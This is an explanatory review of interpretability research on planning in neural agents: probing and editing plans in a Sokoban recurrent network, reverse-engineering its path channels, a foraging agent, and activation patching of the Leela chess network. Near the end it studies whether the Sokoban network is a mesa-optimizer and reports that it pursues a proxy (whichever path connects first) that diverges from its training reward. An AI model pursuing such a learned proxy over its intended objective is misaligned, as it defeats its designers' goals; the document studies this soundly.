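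Taufeeque and colleagues measured how far ahead the stored plan extends. Their probes read all three layers at a square and were tested on hard levels, excluding the first five steps, when the plan was still forming. The box-direction probe had an F1 of 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for the probe for the agent's own movements. It predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, while the median solution in the easiest training set is 30 steps long.

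An agent can represent a plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a ResNet, which keeps no memory between moves, and the box-direction probe reached an F1 of 84.5%. The ResNet recomputes its plan from the board at every move, so the plan doesn't get better as a level goes on. Within a move, most of the improvement comes in the early and middle layers.

### How plans form and change

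When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. From tick to tick, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they met. Some routes changed as they grew. In one level, the early arrows led two boxes to the same target, which was the only target one of them could reach. By the fifth tick, the arrows led the other box to a different target.

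They also altered levels during play. When they put a wall across a planned route, the network formed a route around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of five examples. They conjecture that the network may represent some routes as complete and needing no further work. The network also formed routes on boards without the agent, though on some of these boards the plan later vanished.

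These examples all come from handcrafted levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it. A larger test held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes. The probes' macro F1 rose over the 15 extra ticks, meaning the decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their own network, where the planned routes also became longer.

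### A board with a corridor

In one set of levels, the obvious push is a mistake. For example, the agent might stand directly below box A, with the entrance to a corridor 14 squares long directly above A. The entrance square is a target, and box B and a second target are at the far end of the corridor.

Pushing A up puts it on a target and earns a point immediately, but it blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach B. To solve the level, the agent has to walk around to the left of A, push it right and enter the corridor.

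After the first three ticks, the probe predicts that the agent will arrive at A's square from below, which would push A into the entrance. Without thinking steps, the agent does this and fails. If Bush and colleagues give it thinking steps by holding it still, a route appears near box B and grows back along the corridor. Once the route reaches the entrance, the plan requires the agent to walk through the square that A would block. The probe's prediction for A's square then changes to arrival from the left, and the agent pushes A aside and solves the level.

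If the route grows backward, longer corridors should take more time, and they do. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. One extra step, or three ticks, was therefore enough for about four more squares of corridor.

This is stronger evidence than the general gain from thinking time, because it links the time needed to the distance the plan has to cover. The probes also show a route spreading along the corridor, and the agent later follows that route. Without the probe results, a heuristic that passed a warning along the corridor from B could also explain the longer times in longer corridors.

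### Walking in circles

A DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training encourages this pacing because it gives the network more ticks before a push it can't undo. In levels that the agent solves only when given thinking steps, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early if it doesn't get them.

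The agent made 13,702 cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which started within the first five steps. On hard levels, the box-direction probe's F1 was about 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without one. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The planned routes also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 outside them. However, a plan that starts out worse has more room to improve, so these rates alone don't show why the agent paces.

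Interventions give better evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of early cycles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still instead of circling, while the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed roughly constant.

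The network doesn't seem to clearly represent whether it is pacing. A probe for this reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with about 13% for always answering "yes". The agent delays when its plan is poor, but nobody has found a setting inside the network that switches the delay on.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the stored plan guides the agent, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for a chosen answer to the memory at a square:

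*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ.

The experiment used 200 handcrafted levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The researchers added a vector for "never" on the short route and one for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

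| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's path succeeded surprisingly often, though their success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across sets of vectors. Evidently, just disturbing the short route can make the agent take the long one. The probe vectors worked far more reliably. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route, which suggests that the edit altered the plan and didn't just force a few moves.

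Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 data points from hard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they changed the activations *h* only as much as necessary to raise the score for the chosen direction to a set value *α*:

*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, *α* − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖²,

where *p* is the list of probe weights for that direction. If the score *h* · *p* is 4 and *α* is 30, the edit raises it to exactly 30, and if the score is already above 30, nothing changes. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

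Edits to a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without an obvious deadlock. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

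These last figures probably differ from the success rates above 90% for the agent's path in the handcrafted levels because those levels leave the agent little to decide except which way to walk. On a hard level, the right route depends on which box the agent has to push next, so the plan for the boxes probably overrides an edit to the route. In small test levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that edits to the agent's direction could determine which of two equally good paths it took, while edits to box directions had more influence when many routes were open. Bush and colleagues also found fewer mistakes in the decoded plans for boxes than in those for the agent.

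The edits don't last by themselves. Bush and colleagues had to repeat the "never" edit at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually found a better one. On a nearly empty board, for example, the agent pushed a box along the edited route for four steps, then switched to a shorter route as soon as the edits stopped. Retargeting would have the same problem in a network that kept recomputing its target.

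### When plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies in which probes could read the two concepts more accurately also gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels. This would be expected if the stored plans produce the gain, though general improvement during training could also raise both. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for about two billion steps, and most of the benefit of thinking time emerged within the first 70 million. After that, the benefit kept growing for a while on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. They speculate that the network had learned when it needed to pace.

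### Larger boards

The DRC's grid-shaped core can run on a board of any size, but the layers that turn its memory into a move accept only the original size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next move at each square and a simple rule for combining their outputs. This replacement matched the original network's move about 78% of the time on medium levels. They then tested the modified network on puzzles from public collections without retraining the core.

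It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original dimensions, 38 of 203 that were too large in one dimension, and 64 of 484 that were too large in both. In some collections, the largest solved level had three to four times the area and number of boxes of a training level. One needed 128 thinking steps. This suggests that much of the planning ability is in the core and doesn't depend on memorized boards, though the method still failed on most of the larger puzzles. On simple zigzag courses, it solved every board up to 15 by 15 squares but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, no matter how many thinking steps it was given.

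### A forager in an open world

Sokoban is small, fully visible and has clear endpoints for a route. By contrast, in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that has to survive in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 arena, while seeing only a 9-by-11 window. Food comes in scattered patches that run out temporarily, and predators appear near them. The agent must also drink and sleep. Its reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum, and it gets no extra reward for exploring.

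In a new arena, the trained agent walked in widening loops from its starting point, then began returning directly to food patches it had found. A statistical model of its choices showed that it favoured patches it had visited recently and where it had seen more cows, which it eats, and avoided those where it had met more predators. Agents without memory did much worse. The total reward doesn't reveal this organized behaviour, but an agent could produce it without planning, by remembering good places and walking towards whichever was most attractive at the moment.

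Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders on the network's 512 memory units. The decoders predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the future and the past. Information about the agent's present position may account for part of this accuracy. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena can't go any further east, so its later positions are partly predictable even if it hasn't planned a route.

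The researchers had also trained the agent to report its current position. When they removed this objective, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance and the agent did worse in large arenas. Training on reward alone therefore didn't produce a position code that the decoders could read, whereas the Sokoban agents developed readable plans without an extra objective like this.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a post about the same work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the decoding result "a strong indicator of planning". The evidence is weaker than in Sokoban, however, because they report decoding the agent's future position but not editing that representation to see whether the agent goes elsewhere.

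### What probes leave open

There is strong evidence that the Sokoban agents represent plans, because researchers can read future moves from the agents' memory, and editing those stored moves often changes what the agent does. How the network builds the plan is less clear. Bush and colleagues think the process closely resembles a search that runs forward and backward at once. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that their network doesn't search. They saw it replace one plan with another, but didn't find that it stored several plans at once or attached a value to each. The thinking time a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions an A* search had to examine.

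The decoded arrows fit both accounts. In the corridor level, the network might compare two plans and reject the worse one, or the route extending back from B might simply overwrite whatever conflicts with it. Overwriting doesn't always succeed. In one level that looks easy, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. Probes show the plan before and after a change but not the operation that produces it, so later work examined the weights and described "path channels" that hold routes and "plan extension kernels" that lengthen them.

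These edits also did not change the agent's goal. In the handcrafted levels, an edit counted as a success only if the agent still finished the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to editing a goal when they probed for the target that the agent would fill next. The probe's F1 was 54.3%, and edits based on it worked in 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by the generous count. Even if these edits had worked reliably, they would only have redirected the agent from one target square to another.

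The general aim of getting boxes onto targets is harder to probe for, because it was the same in every training level. It may exist only in the weights that start routes at boxes and targets. An edit that changed this aim would make the agent push boxes to another kind of square, such as squares next to a wall.

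## Reading the planning procedure from a Sokoban network's weights

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights of the DRC agent to find out how these plans form. Members of the same team had probed this agent in 2024. A version of the work appeared at a conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). The agent is small enough to make this analysis practical. According to the slides for the conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, it has 1.28 million weights, about 1% as many as the early language model GPT-2 small.

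### Channels that map future moves

The analysis focuses on each layer's hidden state, the output that the layer passes on, because it carries most of the information from one move to the next. When the researchers replaced the hidden state with its average at the start of every move, the agent solved no levels. Doing the same to the cell state, which Bush and colleagues had probed, lowered performance by only about 21%.

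The hidden state has 96 numbers for every square, 32 in each of the three layers. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel while the network played and found that many of them represent future moves. They call these path channels. A box-right channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. We can read a box's route by starting at the box, moving one square in the direction whose channel is active there, and repeating.

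Some channels mark a move with a negative value instead of a positive one, and many are offset from the real board by a square or two, so the researchers had to correct for both to decipher the maps.

The network needs more than one map for each direction when two boxes have to cross the same square. If the agent will push one box right across a square and, much later, push another box down from it, storing both directions in the same way wouldn't show which push comes first. The network therefore has short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels, which cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then the network copies it into a short-term one. Together, these channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead. A randomly chosen square where a given push will happen has a higher value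 than a randomly chosen square where it won't more than 95% of the time.

### How a path grows

A path begins in the encoder, the layers that first process the picture of the board. The encoder only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so the researchers could merge it with the next layer's weights into a single nine-by-nine-square filter for each channel. These filters show which colours in the picture activate a channel. A box-down channel typically activates just below a box and just above a target, so the network starts one piece of path at the box and another at the target.

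Plan extension kernels then lengthen the pieces. A kernel is a three-by-three grid of weights that the network applies at every square, so that each new value depends on the old values there and on the eight squares around it. If *a*(*r*) is the box-down value in row *r*, counting downwards, the two basic kernels do roughly this:

*a*′(*r*) = *w* · *a*(*r* − 1) and *a*′(*r*) = *w* · *a*(*r* + 1).

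The first copies activity downwards to extend a path away from a box, and the second copies it upwards to extend a path back from a target. If the target is five squares below the box, the encoder might activate the square under the box and the square above the target. One extension from each end then completes the path by filling the two squares between them.

Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn. They have smaller weights than the kernels that extend a path straight ahead, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. Without a stopping signal, it would continue past the target. The encoder and the eight entity channels, which mostly mark where the targets are, prevent this by adding negative values at targets and obstacles.

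The kernels encode the game's rule that pushing a box down moves it to the square below. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call them "part of a learned transition model". A transition model is the part of a planning program that predicts how an action changes the situation. The comparison is only partial because an ordinary transition model would predict the whole board after a push, whereas this network plans for each box separately.

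### Removing bad paths

The same kernels also remove paths. If a path runs into a wall, the network writes a negative value at the path's end. The backward kernel copies that value back along the path one square at a time, so the path disappears from its end towards its start. A different route can then grow from what remains, as in backtracking search. Negative values at the start of a path can spread forwards in the same way.

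In an example from the conference slides, a route with three sections ends at a wall, and negative values spread back from there. When the researchers removed these negative values, the agent ignored the wall. In a larger test, they made such values positive and checked whether the neighbouring square of the path still lost activity. The change prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term channels. The researchers say the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also help the agent choose between directions and avoid trapping boxes. This may well be right, but the evidence for backtracking is still stronger for distant parts of a plan than for the next few moves.

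### Two equally good paths

In a level built to show how the network chooses between paths, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, and both paths are equally long. By the second tick, both are visible in the path channels, and the values for "down" and "right" on the box's own square are almost the same. Over the following ticks, the kernels extend both paths. Meanwhile, on each square, the channel for each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains active. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

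We can see how this works with just two numbers. At the end of training, the average weight from a direction to itself is about 0.5, and from one direction to another about −0.2. If *d* is the value for "down" and *r* the value for "right", each round gives

*d*′ = 0.5*d* − 0.2*r* and *r*′ = 0.5*r* − 0.2*d*.

If *d* starts at 1 and *r* at 0.9, they are 0.32 and 0.25 after one round, so "right" has fallen from 90% of "down" to 78%. It falls to 55% after two rounds and 20% after three, and is negative after four. Both values also shrink towards zero in this simplified version, but in the network other inputs keep adding to them.

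In the real level, "down" wins on the box's square by the sixth tick because its connection to itself is slightly stronger than that of "right". To check that the inhibition was responsible, the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, and both paths then remained active. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so a plan for later can survive on a square that the network is using for something else now.

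In this level the network stores two plans at once, which the 2024 probes hadn't shown, and one suppresses the other. That is enough to count as search, though the comparison between the plans is crude because a fixed bias in the weights breaks the tie.

After the network plans a route for a box, it plans one for the agent. It copies each box push into an agent channel, shifted by one square, because an agent pushing a box down has to stand above it. Similar kernels then find a path from the agent to that position. Four channels pick out the next action at the agent's square, and four more spread it across the board, where the final layers read it.

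### Testing the account

To check their interpretation of the weights, the researchers tested whether the path channels hold the plan. They cleared a group of channels by replacing its values with those the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This removes what the network had built up earlier but keeps what it can compute from a single board.

Clearing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference in channel count can explain only part of the gap. The path channels evidently hold most of the plan that carries over from one move to the next.

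The researchers also tested, on 10,000 moves, whether editing channels could make the agent take a different action. They used the 2024 paper's lenient scoring, which counts a move as a success if the edits produce any one of the alternative actions.

| Channels | Number | What they represent | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent's future steps in one direction | 53.2% |
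| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in several directions | Not reported |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | The coming move | 98.9% |
| Next action across the board | 4 | The coming move | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, some boxes and the agent | Not reported |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown | Not reported |

Edits based on the earlier probes had scored 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The improvement for boxes is within the margins of error, but the improvement for the agent is large. Agent channels probably still score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also counted moves when it was. The nearly perfect scores for the next-action channels are weak evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the output and editing them is close to choosing the move directly.

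The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found the same structure in them. They labeled the channels with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with their labels for the original network (F1 score of 73.7%). On average, the five networks had about 27 channels for box movement and 7 for agent movement. All five had kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most showed the expected pattern of inhibition. The solution therefore isn't an accident of one training run, but all five networks share an architecture and a training procedure, so the result doesn't show that a transformer would learn anything similar.

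The inhibition appeared early in training. For the first 10 million steps, the weights between directions were close to zero. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the run, each direction reinforced itself and inhibited the others. The weights kept growing after that, but the pattern didn't change.

### Making the plan reach further

The analysis also explained why the network had failed on the larger zigzag courses, and suggested a repair. On large boards, activity in the network's path channels faded as a path got longer. The network had trained on small boards, where paths never needed to go very far.

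If each extension keeps 85% of the previous square's value, 20% is left after ten squares and only 9% after fifteen. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 raises the share kept to 102%, so the path no longer fades. The real network is more complicated, but multiplying its weights by 1.2 had a similar effect. The researchers changed only the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state, and again used a probe in place of the output layers. The edited network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 for the original. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level that requires backtracking, which the original could solve at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

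Larger factors are less reliable. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere changed chaotically. Bad paths that don't fade are harder for the network to remove. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, also worked less well than scaling the chosen set.

The researchers used the account to fix a failure on boards unlike those in training, which is a good test of it. The edit changed how far the network can plan, but the agent still pushed boxes onto targets, so this isn't a case of retargeting.

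### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimizers in 2019 but had no example of one. Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They present the Sokoban network as one, citing its planning process and what they regard as its learned value function.

In planning, a value function estimates how good a situation or a plan is, so a program can choose between options. The activity in the path channels partly serves this purpose. Signs of trouble lower the activity along a path, and the network chooses the direction with the most activity. But the researchers call it only "analogous" to a value function, and "sort of a value function" in the slides.

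The same numbers represent both the plan and its value, so the network has no separate score for a whole route. Each square has its own value, which depends on its neighbours and keeps changing until the path settles. Each layer also has its own version of these values.

A more serious difference is that the values don't include path length, although the training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step. This makes no difference in most levels, because paths grow at about the same speed, so the shortest one usually connects first and suppresses the rest. To separate a path's length from how soon it connects, the researchers built a level with two paths from the box to the target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote all but two squares of each path into the network's memory.

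The network chose the longer path, which reached the target with more activity. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. Counting only the point for placing the box and the 0.1 penalty for each push, the short path is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 points and the long one 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. A function that estimated reward would pick the short path both times. The network instead picks whichever path completes first or most strongly.

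Taufeeque and colleagues treat this as a harmless difference between the training reward and what the network pursues. The difference is a small example of what Hubinger and colleagues worried about, since the network learned a proxy that matches the reward in ordinary play but not in an artificial case. It can also be read as evidence against a learned value function, because a network could prefer the first path to connect without estimating the value of anything.

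The network has an output trained to estimate future reward, but it doesn't use that output to choose moves. The researchers think this output probably works by counting active squares in the path channels.

People have questioned whether this network is a mesa-optimizer since 2024, when FAR AI, the research organization behind the work, released it and described it as one. A commenter on the announcement asked whether the network used its extra thinking time to search at all, or whether it might instead be extracting more complex features from the current board, as an ordinary network with more layers would. Another wrote that the agent seemed to plan, but that it wasn't clear it would behave as a utility maximizer.

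The weight analysis largely answers the first doubt. With more ticks, the network extends possible paths, removes some and chooses between others. A deep network without recurrence could do the same by repeating such kernels from layer to layer. Extra feature extraction can therefore also be search if the features represent alternative courses of action, as they do here. The second doubt remains, because the experiment with the two unequal paths shows that the agent doesn't always choose the plan with the highest reward.

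The account is also incomplete. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and some of these seem to matter on harder levels. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares instead of in every direction, and nobody knows how the network does this. Sometimes the agent pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The analysis doesn't explain when or how it switches. This gap matters because the order of pushes often determines whether a level remains solvable. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

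Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. The evidence for a search is now fairly good, though it is clearest for the route of a single box. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. The researchers did not find a separate representation of the goal that boxes should end up on targets. The network pursues that outcome because its weights start paths at targets, stop them there and keep the ones that connect. The network is a mesa-optimizer if this counts as representing an objective, but it probably isn't if the objective has to be a separate representation that the search uses.

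### Where the target enters

Information about the targets enters the procedure in more than one place, and someone who wanted to retarget this network would need to find those places. The encoder detects red squares in the picture, and its filters use them to start and stop paths. The network also stores target positions in the entity channels, which help to stop paths.

The entity channels mostly record what is visible now rather than decisions about where a box should go. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's future moves. For entity channels, the predictions had an average correlation of about 77% with the real activity, which fell to 71% when they used only the current board. For box-movement channels, leaving out future moves reduced the correlation from 66% to 21%.

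At least one of them has a large influence on play. It combines the positions of targets with those of boxes and with the agent's future path. Ablating it changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels, but that doesn't show that it holds the goal.

The paper reports no experiment in which the researchers erased a target from the entity channels and wrote it onto another square. Such an edit would have to overcome the encoder's input, which supplies the real positions again at every tick. It would also have to cover several channels, since more than one marks the targets. The small loss from clearing the 37 other channels is consistent with this, because that group includes the entity channels, and the encoder can restore their contents at the next tick.

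If the edit worked, the network would push boxes to an empty square that it represents as a target. This would change the target's location, much as moving the red square in the picture would.

An edit to the weights could go further. If someone changed every filter that responds to red squares so that it responded to blue ones, the agent might push boxes onto blue squares in any level, wherever they were. That would change the kind of outcome the agent brings about. But we could get the same result by swapping the two colours in the input image, without knowing anything about how the network plans.

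Other goals are harder to write into this network, such as gathering the boxes into a group when no squares are marked. The right place for each box would then depend on where the others were going. The network extends paths from squares that the encoder has already picked out, and it treats each box separately, so there is no obvious place to write such a goal. An editor would have to add a mechanism for choosing the squares.

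FAR AI's *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier, simpler network with a similar limit. The network solves mazes without loops by spreading negative values inwards from dead ends and positive values from the two points it has to connect. A junction becomes negative if all the filled passages leading into it are negative, and positive if one of them is positive, so only the route between the two points ends up positive. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. An editor can choose new endpoints, but can't make the network do anything except find a path between them.

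## Activation patching and look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero was built to win games, unlike the Sokoban agents, which researchers trained for study. Any look-ahead in its policy network has to happen within a single pass, whereas a recurrent agent can process the same board many times. A slightly smaller version of the network, playing on the chess site Lichess without the engine's tree search, reached a rating above 2600, below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

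### One pass over 64 squares

Leela, the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A transformer language model keeps a separate list of activations for each token of text. Leela treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so every layer has 768 numbers for a1, another 768 for a2, and so on. Researchers can therefore look at what the network stores on a particular square, as they did with the Sokoban agents.

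The squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer and 360 in total. For every square, a head gives each of the 64 squares a weight and copies in their information in proportion to those weights. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, called attention entries. If the entry from h4 to g6 is close to 1, nearly everything that g6 receives through that head comes from h4.

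After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that earlier layers might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

Leela's developers have since released stronger networks. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that the design with one token per square added over 100 points to the engine's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength. Some configurations have beaten Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

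### Trained on the results of a search

Leela's training data comes from games that the engine plays against itself. In each position, the tree search visits a move more often if the network suggests it or if it turns out well. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that the policy network learns to predict these visits. If the search visits move *a* a total of *N*(*a*) times, the target probability for that move is

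*π*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) / Σ *N*(*b*),

where the sum runs over all legal moves *b*. Training then lowers −Σ *π*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the network gives to move *a*. If the search makes 800 visits and spends 600 of them on one move, training pushes the network towards giving that move 75%. The network that Jenner and colleagues used learned in this way from the searches of an earlier model.

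Leela's training targets came from a search that looks ahead, so training favoured anything that approximated that search. The targets recorded only how often the search visited each immediate move, not the continuations that made those moves attractive, so the network had to learn its own way to predict those counts. The Sokoban agents received only rewards, so they are better evidence that planning can arise without a planner to imitate. Leela can show only that a network can compress part of a search into a single forward pass.

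### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where Leela was likely to look ahead, since they don't claim it does so in every position. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move. Each puzzle comes with the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

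In the paper's main example, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Anyone who looked only at the first exchange would think White had lost a knight for nothing.

To remove puzzles that simple heuristics can solve, the researchers used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if this network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

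To get a second board for patching, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. They then picked the one that changed the weak network's output least. The two boards therefore differ in a detail that matters to the winning line but that simple heuristics mostly miss. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6.

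They also had to fine-tune Leela, because the original takes recent positions as input along with the current one, and inventing a plausible history for each altered board would have been hard. The fine-tuned network plays from the current position alone and is about as strong as the original.

### The square where the rook will land

The researchers ran Leela on the real board and replaced the activations of one square in one layer at a time with those from the altered board. In the knight puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in late ones. The effects of h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two boards differ on h6 and the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6. The effect of h4 is more surprising, because the rook doesn't reach that square until the third move and the network is selecting only the first.

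The same thing happened across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size takes a probability from 50% to 13%.

For comparison, the researchers excluded the landing squares of the first and third moves and the altered square, then found the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These maximums averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. The third move's landing square is therefore unlikely to matter only because busy squares matter in general.

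Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. Alternatively, the patch may remove the opponent's best defence from the network's calculation, which wouldn't make the first move look any worse.

These results show that Leela uses information stored on h4, but not what that information is. It might be that a rook can go there, or only that the square is a weak point in Black's position. The attention heads provide more specific evidence.

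### Heads that carry information between moves

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect on average. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, those squares are h4 and g6, and the network needs the information at g6 to score the knight move. In 29.8% of puzzles, the entry linking the two landing squares was larger than all the other 4,095 in the head.

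The researchers then set this one entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The single entry's effect is surprisingly large, given that the network has about 1.5 million attention entries. But in most puzzles the drop was below 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route by which the third move affects the first.

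The order of the effects across layers is also consistent with look-ahead. Patching the third move's landing square has its largest effect around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12, patching the first move's landing square has the largest effect.

Other heads have attention patterns that follow the moves of particular pieces. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspecting examples. They suspected that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece will do after it has moved. For instance, if a rook will move to h4, a rook head can connect h4 to the squares a rook there would attack.

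To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, which excludes the knight puzzle. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

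This is better evidence of look-ahead than patching squares alone, because the damage depends on which piece will move. A general marker for important squares wouldn't obviously depend on rook heads in one puzzle and knight heads in another. But these heads probably also do simpler jobs, such as tracking which pieces attack each other now. The test also leaves out kings, pawns and queens, because the dataset has few puzzles that begin with a king move, pawns capture differently from how they move, and Leela seems to handle queens mostly by combining its rook and bishop heads.

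### Reading the third move

The probe tests more directly whether the network encodes the third move. Its design copies the way L12H12 compares two squares. If *h*₁ is the list of activations on the first move's landing square and *h*ᵧ the list for some other square *y*, the probe gives *y* the score

*s*(*y*) = (*Uh*ᵧ) · (*Vh*₁) + *c*,

where training sets the tables of weights *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. A higher score means that *y* is more likely to be where the third move lands. In the knight puzzle, *h*₁ comes from g6, and h4 should get the highest score.

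The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, the probe found the correct landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe therefore isn't computing the line by itself. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the work with 23,601 solved puzzles, their probe reached 90%.

This accuracy is possible because of how the puzzles were selected. Each has one clear line that Leela goes on to play, so there is only one third move to predict. In a quiet position where the opponent has five reasonable replies, the best third move would depend on the reply, and no probe could be this accurate.

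### How far the evidence reaches

The researchers chose the 22,500 puzzles, about 2.5% of those they started with, because look-ahead was likely to matter in them, so the results don't show how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on it. The effects are uneven even among these puzzles. In *38.3*, an episode of a podcast on risks from AI (Filan, 2024), Erik Jenner acknowledges that the interventions have no effect in some of them. His team looked at several of these cases and found plausible reasons, but he accepts that this may not convince readers.

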